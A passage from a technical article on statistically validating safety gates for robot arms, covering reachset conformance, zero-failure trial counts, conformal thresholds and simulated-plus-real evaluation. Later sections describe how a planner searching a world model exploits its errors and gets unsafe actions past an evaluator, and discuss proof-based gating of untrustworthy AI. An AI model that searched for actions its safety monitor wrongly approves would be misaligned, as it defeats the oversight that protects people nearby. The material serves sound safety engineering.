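In a simple case, a gripper moves along a line, and the engineers add an unknown push of up to α cm to each simulated step. After k steps, the real gripper can be up to kα cm from the nominal prediction. If the recorded errors are 0.4 cm after one step, 0.5 cm after two and 1.2 cm after four, then α must be at least 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3 cm respectively. The smallest α that satisfies all three is 0.4 cm, which gives a margin of 8 cm after 20 steps. This margin allows for a push in the same direction at every step, which the random disturbances in the sampling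 method would almost never produce.

In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) applied the method to contact, where simulators are often weakest. They had two three-joint robot arms strike a wooden board and fitted a model to ten recordings from one arm, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The predicted sets contained all the measurements from 15 further impacts at three speeds between those two. They did not contain all the measurements at 0.25 m/s, which is above the arm's normal working speed. The harder impact tilted the arm's mounting, an effect absent from the slower recordings.

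After the researchers added one recording at 0.25 m/s, the new model also enclosed the arm's other fast impacts, but its sets were wider. In the versions that favour precise positions, the allowance for the measured contact force grew from about ±154 N to ±240 N. One recording from the second arm was nearly enough to extend the original model to that arm. A few of the second arm's measurements lay outside the predicted set, by less than 0.2 mm and for 0.05 seconds.

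How often will a new run stay inside the sets? Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a formula for the expected coverage, the probability that a whole new run stays inside at every time step:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − p / (n + 1)

Here p is the number of uncertainty parameters fitted to the data, and n is the number of test cases. The formula is closely related to conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from held-out data. It requires exchangeability, which means the new run could swap places with any test run without changing the joint probability. The coverage it gives is an average over possible sets of test runs, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage.

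Lützow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car brake. They fitted six uncertainty parameters to six braking runs, some with a wet or corroded disc, and the resulting sets also contained two runs they had held back. But for so few runs, the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With six parameters, guaranteeing 95% would take 119 runs, and 99% would take 599. All their runs used the same pressure command, so the guarantee wouldn't extend to gentle or repeated braking. The researchers say that useful guarantees would take many more tests, with more varied commands.

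They then doubled one setting in the brake's pressure controller. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the next run, the brake responded faster than the old model allowed, and the measurements fell outside the predicted sets. The researchers enlarged the model to include the new run. When no new data exist yet, they suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgment, which they note carries no statistical guarantee. A robot's error bound is likewise out of date after its control software changes, even if the simulator is unchanged.

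They also prove that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts run in sequence, in parallel or in a feedback loop. This partly answers the complaint that there is no formula for deriving a system's credibility from the credibility of its parts. The combined sets are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole system, because they allow for worst-case behaviour in every part at the same time.

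The statistical guarantee carries over to the assembled system only if each part's test cases are exchangeable with what that part experiences there. The test cases for the person at the bench aren't, because they are recordings of people working alone, which contain no flinches. Combining a model fitted to those recordings with a good model of the arm doesn't fix this.

### When the object is unknown

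An accurate simulator can still predict badly if an object's weight or friction is unknown. The evaluator can then simulate the action for many plausible values and use the worst result as its margin. For example, if an arm nudges a mug to 0.5 m/s and the friction coefficient is between 0.15 and 0.35, the mug slides between 3.6 and 8.5 cm. The evaluator should approve the nudge only if the edge of the bench is more than 8.5 cm away.

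*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on a simulated task in which one robot arm hands a box to another. The evaluator isn't given the box's mass or its friction against the grippers, so it first simulates the whole task with a best guess for both. At each moment it computes a risk score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the box is starting to slip or a motor has reached its limit. It then simulates just one step from each of the riskiest moments, for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

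This shortcut saves a lot of computation. The researchers' desktop computer ran the simulation 1.8 times faster than real time, so full two-second runs for every combination, one after another, would take about 43 minutes. But each one-step test starts from the position the best-guess run had reached. If the real box is much heavier than guessed, the arms may already be somewhere else by then. Johansson and colleagues suggest doing full runs for several guesses to reduce this problem.

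The evaluator averages the scores, weighted by the probability of each combination, and accepts the action if the average is below 0.75 at every moment tested. With large initial uncertainty, the averages were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so it refused the action. The researchers then gave the evaluator narrower ranges for mass and friction to imitate the effect of a probing action, such as carefully lifting the box to feel its weight, though no robot performed one. The averages fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the evaluator accepted the action. The example shows how better knowledge of an object can justify a smaller margin.

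The weak point is the average, because a score below 0.75 can still mean that the box slips in almost three quarters of the plausible cases, if the others are harmless. It would be better for a gate to limit the share of cases that fail, for instance to 1%. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no absolute guarantee. It also covers only the quantities that someone has chosen to vary, so testing a range of friction coefficients will not reveal that the mug tips over instead of sliding.

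### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions in every case they allow. For the gripper on a line, the conclusion might be that it stays outside the harmful set for 20 steps as long as no push exceeds 0.4 cm. Even if every push were exactly 0.4 cm, either left or right, there would be 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. A test of 300 random sequences would almost certainly miss the one that pushes left every time. Computing the reachable set covers all of these sequences, and those with smaller pushes, in one calculation.

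The 0.4 cm still comes from measurements. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have recorded but can't prove it in general, because they can't compute everything a physical robot might do. If the assumption holds in 95% of runs, the proof guarantees safety only in those runs. The proof also depends on a correct estimate of where the arm and the person are at the start, on commands reaching the motors on time, and on a definition of harm that covers the real dangers.

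Still, the proof means the team doesn't have to look for dangerous combinations of small errors. They can concentrate on whether any single error exceeds its bound, which is much easier to measure.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be any suitable mathematical description and needn't be learned from data. A robot's gate built on this principle would release an action only if it came with a valid proof.

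They argue that the main alternatives can't provide enough assurance. Tests cover a limited number of situations, and a capable AI may propose an action unlike any that its developers tried. A proof is valid regardless of what proposed the action, so the gate can work even if the AI is untrustworthy. The program that checks the proof can also be short enough for people to inspect, even if the AI that found the proof is too complex to understand.

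One objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. A proof about contact forces based on Tang and Althoff's first model could have been logically valid and still wrong about the impact at 0.25 m/s, because the model did not include a tilting mount. People are harder to model than mounts, and there are more such omissions to find when an AI is allowed to do more.

One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to include what really happens among the possibilities it allows, and a crude model can do that. Instead of predicting where a person's hand will go, for example, engineers could assume only that it never moves faster than 2 m/s. (They would have to measure that too, since a startled person may be quicker.)

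Under this assumption, the arm would hardly ever move at the bench. Suppose it moves at 0.5 m/s, its cameras and software take 0.2 seconds to react, and it then brakes to a stop in 0.1 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds, the arm travels 12.5 cm and the hand can travel 60 cm. To guarantee 10 cm of clearance until it stops, the arm must start reacting when the hand is still 82.5 cm away. A person sitting at the bench is nearly always closer than that.

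Another approach is to change the robot's surroundings so that a simple model is accurate. The pressure pads in the arm's specification do this by detecting a lifted hand without waiting for the cameras. A proof could then justify the arc over the hand, but only while the person keeps both hands on the pads. A robot can also check some of its assumptions as it works and stop when one fails, if stopping is safe and the warning comes early enough.

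These replies are convincing for a narrow task in a controlled place. They extend to AI systems in general only if engineers can find models that allow for everything that may really happen without ruling out nearly every useful action. The reachset conformance experiments described here produced such models, within limits, for a car brake and two arms striking a board. A household robot would need such a model for every room, object and person it encounters.

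## How many real trials support a "safe" verdict?

Engineers have such models only for narrow tasks, so most evaluators also need real trials that compare their verdicts with what happens. The number of trials needed depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out, and many trials that look relevant don't count toward that number.

### Why hours don't count

Suppose the arm works at the bench for 1,000 hours without a false approval. At two decisions a second, the evaluator has made 7.2 million decisions. But if the controller proposed only 20 unsafe actions in that time, the evaluator had only 20 chances to make a false approval. If the controller had proposed none, an evaluator that approved everything would also have made no false approvals.

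The false approval rate used here, ε, is the share of all unsafe actions that the evaluator approves, where an unsafe action is one that would actually cause harm as defined. To support a claim about ε, the team therefore needs unsafe actions that the evaluator refused as well as ones it approved.

### The zero-failure bound

If an evaluator approves a share ε of unsafe actions, the probability that it refuses N independent ones in a row is (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 5% and N = 59, this is 4.8%. An evaluator with a false approval rate of 5% or more would therefore pass a test of 59 unsafe cases less than one time in 20. If the arm's evaluator passes, the team can be 95% confident that its rate is below 5%. In general, the team needs

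(1 − ε)^N ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The 600 trials behind the wheeled robots' error bound came from the same reasoning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) starts from the number of trials and uses the formula to calculate the highest plausible failure rate. After 20 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8%.

One false approval doesn't have to end the test. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives a general condition, taken from earlier work by Lin and Bansal, for a test with k failures:

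Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N trials if the true rate is ε, and 1 − β is the confidence. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. At 95% confidence, the team needs these numbers of unsafe cases:

| False approval rate to rule out | With no false approvals | With one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
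| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose one of these tests before it starts. Suppose it plans 59 cases, sees one false approval, and extends the test to 93. This gives an evaluator with a true false-approval rate of 5% a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%. If the team repairs the evaluator after a false approval, the repaired version counts as a new evaluator, and the team must restart the count with new cases.

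The cases must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously. A four-second reach towards a foam hand contains eight decisions but counts as one case. Likewise, 59 reaches on one afternoon with the same glove and camera calibration provide less evidence than 59 reaches spread over several weeks.

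The arm's specification limits a different rate, allowing at most 1 approved reach in 10,000 to bring the moving arm within 10 cm of the person. Testing this directly would take 29,956 approved reaches without a violation. The team can reduce the number by separately measuring how often the controller proposes unsafe reaches and how often the evaluator approves them. If 1 proposed reach in 100 is unsafe, and the evaluator approves at most 1% of unsafe reaches, then roughly 1 approval in 10,000 is wrong. Testing the 1% limit takes 299 unsafe cases. The 1 in 100 comes from a record of what the controller proposes at the bench, and it needs a margin because it is uncertain too. If a new controller proposes unsafe reaches twice as often, the team can update the controller's rate and keep the evaluator's, provided the new unsafe reaches resemble the old ones.

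### Setting the threshold from unsafe cases

The bound so far applies to an evaluator whose threshold is already fixed. In the arm's specification, the threshold of 18 cm came from adding up four tolerances. The team could instead let the unsafe cases determine it, using conformal prediction. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, adapted this statistical method to robot warning systems. For the arm, a simple version works like this:

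1. Freeze the simulator, then run reaches over foam hands until 19 of them have really brought the arm within 10 cm.
2. For each of these 19 reaches, take the clearance that the simulator had predicted. This is the score.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Use the highest score as the threshold, and approve a new reach only if its predicted clearance is greater.

If the highest score among the 19 unsafe reaches is 16.2 cm, the threshold is 16.2 cm. The evaluator will then wrongly approve a new unsafe reach only if the simulator predicts more than 16.2 cm of clearance for it, which would give it the highest score of all 20. If the new reach is exchangeable with the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a false approval is at most 1/20, or 5%.

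By the same argument, a level δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe cases, so a 1% level requires 99. With fewer cases, even the highest score isn't a strict enough threshold, and the evaluator can keep the guarantee only by refusing everything. With more cases, the team can use a lower score as the threshold. For example, with 39 cases it can use the second-highest, because a new case ranks first or second out of 40 with probability 2/40, or 5%. The threshold then no longer depends on the worst prediction, so the evaluator usually refuses fewer safe reaches.

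This works for any simulator and any distribution of errors. It does require exchangeability, which can fail once the robot is in use.

### Why 19 cases suffice here and 59 above

Both numbers correspond to a 5% level, but they support different guarantees. If 1,000 teams each collected their own 19 unsafe cases and set their own threshold, the false approval rate would average 5% across teams. But some teams would happen to draw 19 easy cases and set their threshold too low.

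A team's threshold is too low if none of its 19 cases is among the 5% of unsafe actions with the highest scores. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, so about 380 of the 1,000 teams would have an evaluator that approves more than 5% of unsafe actions. About 135 would have one that approves more than 10%. The average is still 5% because the other teams have lower rates.

A team needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident in its own threshold, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. The zero-failure test requires the same number.

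According to Luo and colleagues, an average 5% chance of a missed warning is a meaningful figure for a driver, who seldom gets into more than one dangerous situation. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because failures may be correlated. The arm's evaluator is more like the fleet. It applies one threshold to every reach for months, so if the threshold is too low, the same person is exposed to the higher risk every day. The team should therefore use the larger numbers.

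Luo and colleagues estimate that the stronger guarantee needs many more cases, around 1/ε². Their formula gives about 600 for a 5% false-approval rate at 95% confidence, but it uses a general inequality that is loose when failures are rare. The exact calculation requires only 59 cases if there are no false approvals, about three times as many as the conformal method.

### Warnings and safety probabilities

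Luo and colleagues tested their method on recorded city driving. An existing program predicted where other road users would go, and the system had to warn the driver if one would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set the threshold, the share of unsafe situations without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit. In one of the two datasets, the system gave warnings in well under 1% of safe situations.

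They repeated the 100 random splits of the data at several levels and describe the variation between splits as very low. At a 6% level on the second dataset, the variance was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points. That is a wide spread around 6%, though part of it probably comes from having few unsafe cases in each test set.

In a second experiment, the system had to warn when a robot would fail to pick up an object. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave needless warnings for 11% of the good grasps. With the limit at 10%, it missed 10% and gave needless warnings for 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the system still kept to its limit, but only by warning about at least 90% of the good grasps. A simulator's quality therefore shows in its rate of needless warnings, not in whether the conformal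 guarantee holds.

Later work tries to give the gate a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a probability is calibrated if about 90% of the situations given a 90% chance of staying safe do stay safe. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted this chance from camera images, partly with world models, for two simulated systems and for small physical race cars. When predicting 90 frames ahead for the physical cars, one predictor gave probabilities that differed from the actual shares of safe outcomes by 28 percentage points on average. Recalibration on held-out data reduced the difference to 7 points.

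They then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. The bounds, set for 95% coverage, contained the true error in 96% to 98.5% of cases and averaged 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the system. Bounds this wide are useful for planning, but too coarse for a gate that must block any action with more than a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. They also apply to averages over groups of similar predictions, so they don't cover the probability for a single reach.

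Predicting far ahead is also still hard when the evaluator gives probabilities. When Mao and colleagues used plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts, their most accurate predictor for a simulated racing car misclassified 18% of unsafe situations as safe at 60 frames ahead, and 36% at 180 frames.

### The price in false refusals

Any evaluator can meet a strict limit on false approvals by refusing more actions. How many more it has to refuse depends on how well it can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. For filters based on world models, Mootz and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the overlap.

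Recorded actions are sorted into cells with similar latent states and similar commands. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 100 safe actions fall into three cells of 60, 30 and 10, and only the cell of 30 also contains an unsafe action, the overlap is 30%.

They prove that a filter which makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every unsafe action in the data. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, so it also refuses all the safe actions in those cells. If it refuses only those cells, it refuses exactly this share of safe actions.

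Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands at a random place in each run. It is visible in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed. An action is unsafe if the ball touches the block or a wall during the push or while braking afterwards. The designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

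- a classifier learns from the labels, on top of a world model trained without them
- the world model itself learns from the labels, along with its usual training
- a separate encoder learns from the labels alone, and the planner keeps its original world model.

They set each filter's threshold by conformal prediction at a 2% level, using one unsafe action from each of 598 runs:

| Measure | Classifier on top | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder |
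|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions approved | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions approved, among those caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters approve about 2% of unsafe actions, as intended, but the filter with the separate encoder refuses about half as many safe actions as the other two. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Runs ending in a collision with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and those ending in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%.

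Tightening the limit from 5% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 11.4% to 28.0% for the separate encoder, and from 19.5% to 66.8% for the classifier on top.

These numbers come from one simulated maze, and they depend partly on how well each classifier learned. Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on the exact positions of the ball and the block. Even with nothing left out, it refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than with the separate encoder. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%. The overlap is useful for comparing designs at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how many safe actions a finished filter will refuse, because a trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell.

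The row on the block matters most for safety. The classifier on top keeps to its 2% limit overall but approves 15.3% of the unsafe actions caused by the block. The overall rate stays low because most unsafe actions involve only the walls. The same could happen at the bench, where an evaluator could approve very few unsafe reaches overall but still approve most of those towards a dark sleeve. The team can avoid this by counting each kind of unsafe case separately. To rule out a 5% rate of wrong approvals for bare hands, gloves, light sleeves and dark sleeves, it needs 59 cases of each, or 236 in total.

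Using one threshold for all situations can also make the evaluator needlessly strict. Hu points out that if a filter is unreliable only in some situations, a standard conformal test can reach the required level only by restricting the robot everywhere. In a simulated driving task, Hu certified a less restrictive filter by testing and using it only when the car could reliably infer the other road user's intent.

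### When no threshold can help

Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each filter responded to the block. The scenes in each pair had the same ball, goal and action and differed only in the position of the block, which made the action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other.

The two scenes in each pair had almost the same latent state, so the classifier built on it gave them almost the same score and never distinguished them. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and approved it in both scenes of the other 116, making one mistake per pair, for a total of 484 false refusals and 116 false approvals. A stricter threshold would turn some of the false approvals into false refusals, but the total would stay at 600. With the separate encoder, which had learned to represent the block, the decision was right in both scenes of 86% of the pairs.

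The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded that information, so a second encoder could recover it. No encoder can recover information that isn't in the sensor data, so for the opaque mug, the team has to add a sensor, such as a scale in the gripper, or have the arm handle every mug as if it were full.

### Adding simulated trials to a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, so a team with 60 real trials may want to add 2,000 simulated ones. Simply pooling them would carry the simulator's errors into the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, avoid this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few real results to correct many predicted ones. Their version, SureSim, repeats every real trial in simulation with the same object in the same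 place. One form of the estimate is

estimate = average of the N extra simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

The last term is called the rectifier. Suppose the simulated trials give a false approval rate of 3%, and in 100 pairs the evaluator approves 5 unsafe reaches in reality and 4 in simulation. The rectifier is then +1 percentage point, and the estimate is 4%.

These simulated trials need a second, more detailed simulator to stand in for reality. Running them in the evaluator's own simulator would leave no simulation gap, as in the simulated corridor runs.

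The simulated trials improve the estimate only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. In the earlier example of controllers A, B and C, the simulation gave exactly the right rates, but its results differed from the real ones on 22 of the 60 reaches. The variance of the differences is 0.37, compared with 0.19 for the real results alone, so adding that simulation would make the estimate less precise.

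Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them on a plate or in a box. They measured average task success, not false approvals. For one controller, paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they limited the second controller's test to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and SureSim did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

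Pairing is often impractical because someone has to reproduce each real scene in the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require it. To test a candidate rate, such as 5%, the team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each real trial before seeing the result. The odds are fair if the true rate is 5%. In that case, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20 units, so if it does, the team can reject 5% with 95% confidence. A collection of simulators helps the team choose its bets, but only real trials change the amount of money. Bad simulators therefore make the result less precise without making the guarantee false. The team can also check the result after every trial and stop whenever it likes, which the fixed test of 59 cases doesn't allow.

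In experiments that included data from three kinds of real robot, this method gave intervals that were on average about half as wide as those of other methods, but only about 10% narrower with ten or fewer trials.

Neither method can reduce the number of real unsafe cases below 59. Each time the evaluator correctly refuses an unsafe action, the boldest possible bet against a 5% false-approval rate multiplies the money by 1/0.95. A stake of 1 unit grows to 19.6 after 58 correct refusals in a row and to 20.6 after 59, which passes the 20 needed for 95% confidence. Simulation can't replace these cases because the evaluator might approve 5% of unsafe actions due to something that no simulator includes. With fewer than 59 real cases, the chance of seeing no sign of this would be more than 5%, however many simulations the team ran. A team that uses fewer has to assume that its simulator is accurate,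 which the trials were meant to test.

Simulations and finer measurements can still reduce the number of real trials needed elsewhere. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers needed 80 trials to establish a difference when they recorded only success or failure, but 18 when they used a continuous score. The arm's team should also record each clearance in centimetres. If every reach clears the hand by exactly 10.1 cm, there are no violations, but the margin is so close to the limit that it is a clear warning.

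### Collecting unsafe cases without hurting anyone

In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) chose simulated systems partly because real recordings rarely contain many safety violations. A team that needs 299 violations on a real robot therefore has to produce them deliberately.

One way to run enough real trials safely is to replace the injury with a harmless event that tests the same prediction. For the small race cars in the 2025 study, crossing the line between two lanes counted as unsafe. One dataset Chen and Weng use comes from a robot that aims at a reflector instead of pushing a peg into a hole, so a miss damages nothing. At the bench, the arm can come within 10 cm of a foam hand as often as necessary. The team first has to check, with the arm switched off, that the cameras locate foam hands and real hands equally well. Otherwise, the trials will miss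 errors that only occur with real hands.

Slowing the arm down also makes the trials safer, but the arm's lag grows with its speed, so 299 correct refusals at 0.1 m/s don't support a claim about the evaluator at 0.5 m/s. Running the trials at full speed with nobody in the room is better.

The most representative unsafe cases come from ordinary work. The team can mount the foam hand on a motorised stand, move it the way real people's hands moved in recordings at the same bench, and let the controller propose reaches as usual. The arm performs every reach, whatever the evaluator's verdict, and the team keeps those that come too close to the hand. If 1 reach in 100 is unsafe, collecting 299 unsafe ones takes about 30,000 reaches, or 83 hours at ten seconds each. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% would take ten times as long.

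Staging dangerous situations is faster. This is legitimate in principle because the threshold depends only on the unsafe cases. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from their data, the results did not noticeably change. But staging can change what kinds of unsafe case the team collects. If someone always puts the foam hand in the middle of the arm's path, the simulator predicts a collision every time and the evaluator easily refuses. At a real bench, the dangerous cases are more often hands near the edge of the 10 cm zone or hands that have just started to move. The team could record 59 correct refusals of obvious collisions and still learn almost nothing about how the evaluator handles these cases.

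The team also shouldn't use the evaluator's own simulator to pick the situations to stage. That would select reaches the simulator predicts to be unsafe and leave out unsafe reaches it predicts to be safe, which are the false approvals the test is supposed to find. Choosing hand positions and movements at random from the recordings avoids this, though many of the resulting reaches will be safe.

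## Does the validation still hold once the evaluator chooses the actions?

In the trials over foam hands, the arm performed every reach, whether or not the evaluator approved it. Once the gate is active, the arm performs only approved reaches, which can undermine the validation in two ways. The gate changes which situations the arm gets into, so the earlier trials no longer represent its work. And a planner that keeps searching until the evaluator approves an action tends to find unsafe actions that the evaluator approves by mistake.

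### How the gate changes the situations

Suppose the arm's fallback action is to stop. Nothing stopped the arm during the trials, so most reaches started from its rest position. With the gate active, the arm often stops halfway across the bench, and the next reach starts there, with the gripper blocking a camera's view of the hand.

If the evaluator wrongly approves 1% of unsafe reaches from the rest position and 10% of those from halfway, and a tenth of the unsafe reaches in the trials started halfway, then its overall false approval rate in the trials would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If half of them start halfway once the gate is active, the rate rises to 5.5%, although the evaluator and the arm are the same as before. The person's behavior may change too, since someone who notices that the arm always avoids their hand may stop pulling it back. The corridor experiment gives reason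 for caution, because its simulation came close to the real time in danger with the consequence engine off but far understated it with the engine on.

Adjusting the gate to fit new measurements can make those measurements out of date. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, studied a safety filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. They measured prediction errors over single steps of 0.1 seconds and used a 90% bound on them as a safety margin. In simulation, adding this margin raised the share of drives that always kept the required distance from 83% to 88%. But the 90% bound applies to a single step, not to a whole drive, which had up to 500 steps. A team could instead set the margin from the largest error in each complete drive. The filter would then brake at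 different moments and take the car into different situations from those in which the errors were recorded. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a change requires new calibration or a separate bound on its effect.

One solution is to freeze the controller, evaluator, gate and fallback action, then test them together on new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for controllers that switch to a safe policy when a filter intervenes. The zero-failure bound then applies to whole runs instead of unsafe proposals, so if 59 independent runs are all safe, the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

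*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance for the next change:

new margin = bound measured under the current policy + M

M is an upper bound on how much switching to the new policy can increase the errors. If errors stay below 3 cm now and the switch can add at most 1 cm, the new policy starts with a margin of 4 cm. The team then measures again under the new policy. M is hard to know, especially when it depends on how a person will react to an arm that moves differently.

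### Twenty chances of a false approval

Suppose a planner proposes 20 paths to the mug, all unsafe, and the evaluator has an independent 5% chance of approving each one. The probability that it rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance that it approves at least one, in which case the gate will release an unsafe path.

Errors are rarely independent. For example, if the cameras place the hand too low, the evaluator may approve every path over it. In the last column below, all errors are of this kind and occur in 5% of situations. In the middle column, the cameras misplace the hand in 4% of situations, and independent errors on single paths make up the rest of the 5%.

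| Unsafe paths proposed | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% | 5% |

Shared errors make a false approval less likely in any one situation, but a shared error affects every path when it occurs. With 20 paths, the average number of wrongly approved paths is one in each of the three columns.

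The table assumes that the planner picks its candidates without regard to the evaluator's errors. Many planners use the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones, so if an error raises a path's score, they propose more paths like it. The ranking makes this worse because a path that passes close to the hand is shorter than an arc over it, so if the evaluator approves both, the unsafe one may well score higher on the task.

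To keep the chance of any false approval among 20 fixed candidates below 5%, however their errors are correlated, the team must keep the false-approval rate for each candidate at or below 0.25%. Showing that takes 1,197 unsafe cases without a false approval, instead of 59. The team could also calibrate for the whole set of candidates. In each of 19 test situations that contain an unsafe path, the arm performs all 20 candidates over a foam hand, and the team records the highest clearance the simulator predicted for any path that turned out to be unsafe. The team uses the largest of these 19 values as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, a new situation that contains an unsafe path has at most a 5% chance of producing any false approval, averaged over possible test sets. This takes 380 real reaches, and it works only if the planner would propose the same candidates whatever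 the threshold.

### The optimizer's curse and model exploitation

The option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, because its estimate is high partly by luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Suppose 20 paths all clear the hand by 9 cm, and the simulator's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The highest of the 20 predictions will average 12.7 cm, so the simulator will overestimate the chosen path's clearance by an average of 3.7 cm, even though it is unbiased for each path. If all 20 predictions had the same error, choosing the highest would add no bias.

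Checking the chosen path with a second simulator, fitted to separate data, guards against errors that are due to chance. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this check can fail when the models have systematic errors, even if they are accurate on held-out data. They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could improve employment. Standard methods, which use a model both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, estimated gains of around 60%. For the arm, a second simulator that also assumes a motionless hand would rate the same dangerous paths as safe.

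In reinforcement learning, where software learns behaviour by trial and error, often in a simulator, researchers call this problem model exploitation. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often it happens when a planner searches with a world model. In one task, an agent had to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner tested 300 action sequences in the world model, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers also executed the current plan.

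The share of plans that reached the goal fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of the 122 problems that a plan from at least one round had solved. The share of solved problems lost in this way was between 14% and 68% in seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

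In the door task, the researchers traced the failures to the training data. The recorded positions changed only half as much as the images showed, so the world model underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's ordinary validation results had looked normal. After retraining on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

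No score that Tian and colleagues tried reliably separated the failing plans from the working ones, because the planner had already made the predicted future look good. Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced the share of problems lost only to 37%. They then used a small network to infer, from the predicted states, the actions that would have caused them. Penalising plans whose actions didn't match reduced the share to 10%, but did not significantly help the six planners that had lost few problems.

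These experiments were all simulated and concerned missed goals, not injuries. But a planner that searches for paths the evaluator approves uses the same mechanism, so the arm's team should test the paths its planner selects after a full search. Testing random paths would seldom reveal the same errors.

### Reusing old data by reweighting it

When a new controller takes over, a team can sometimes reuse its old test data by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the new use. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on a fixed world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image. Their data were 192 transitions from 15 episodes in which a real arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. Each transition pairs the recent images and actions with the image that followed. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual features, so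 it can't be expressed in centimetres.

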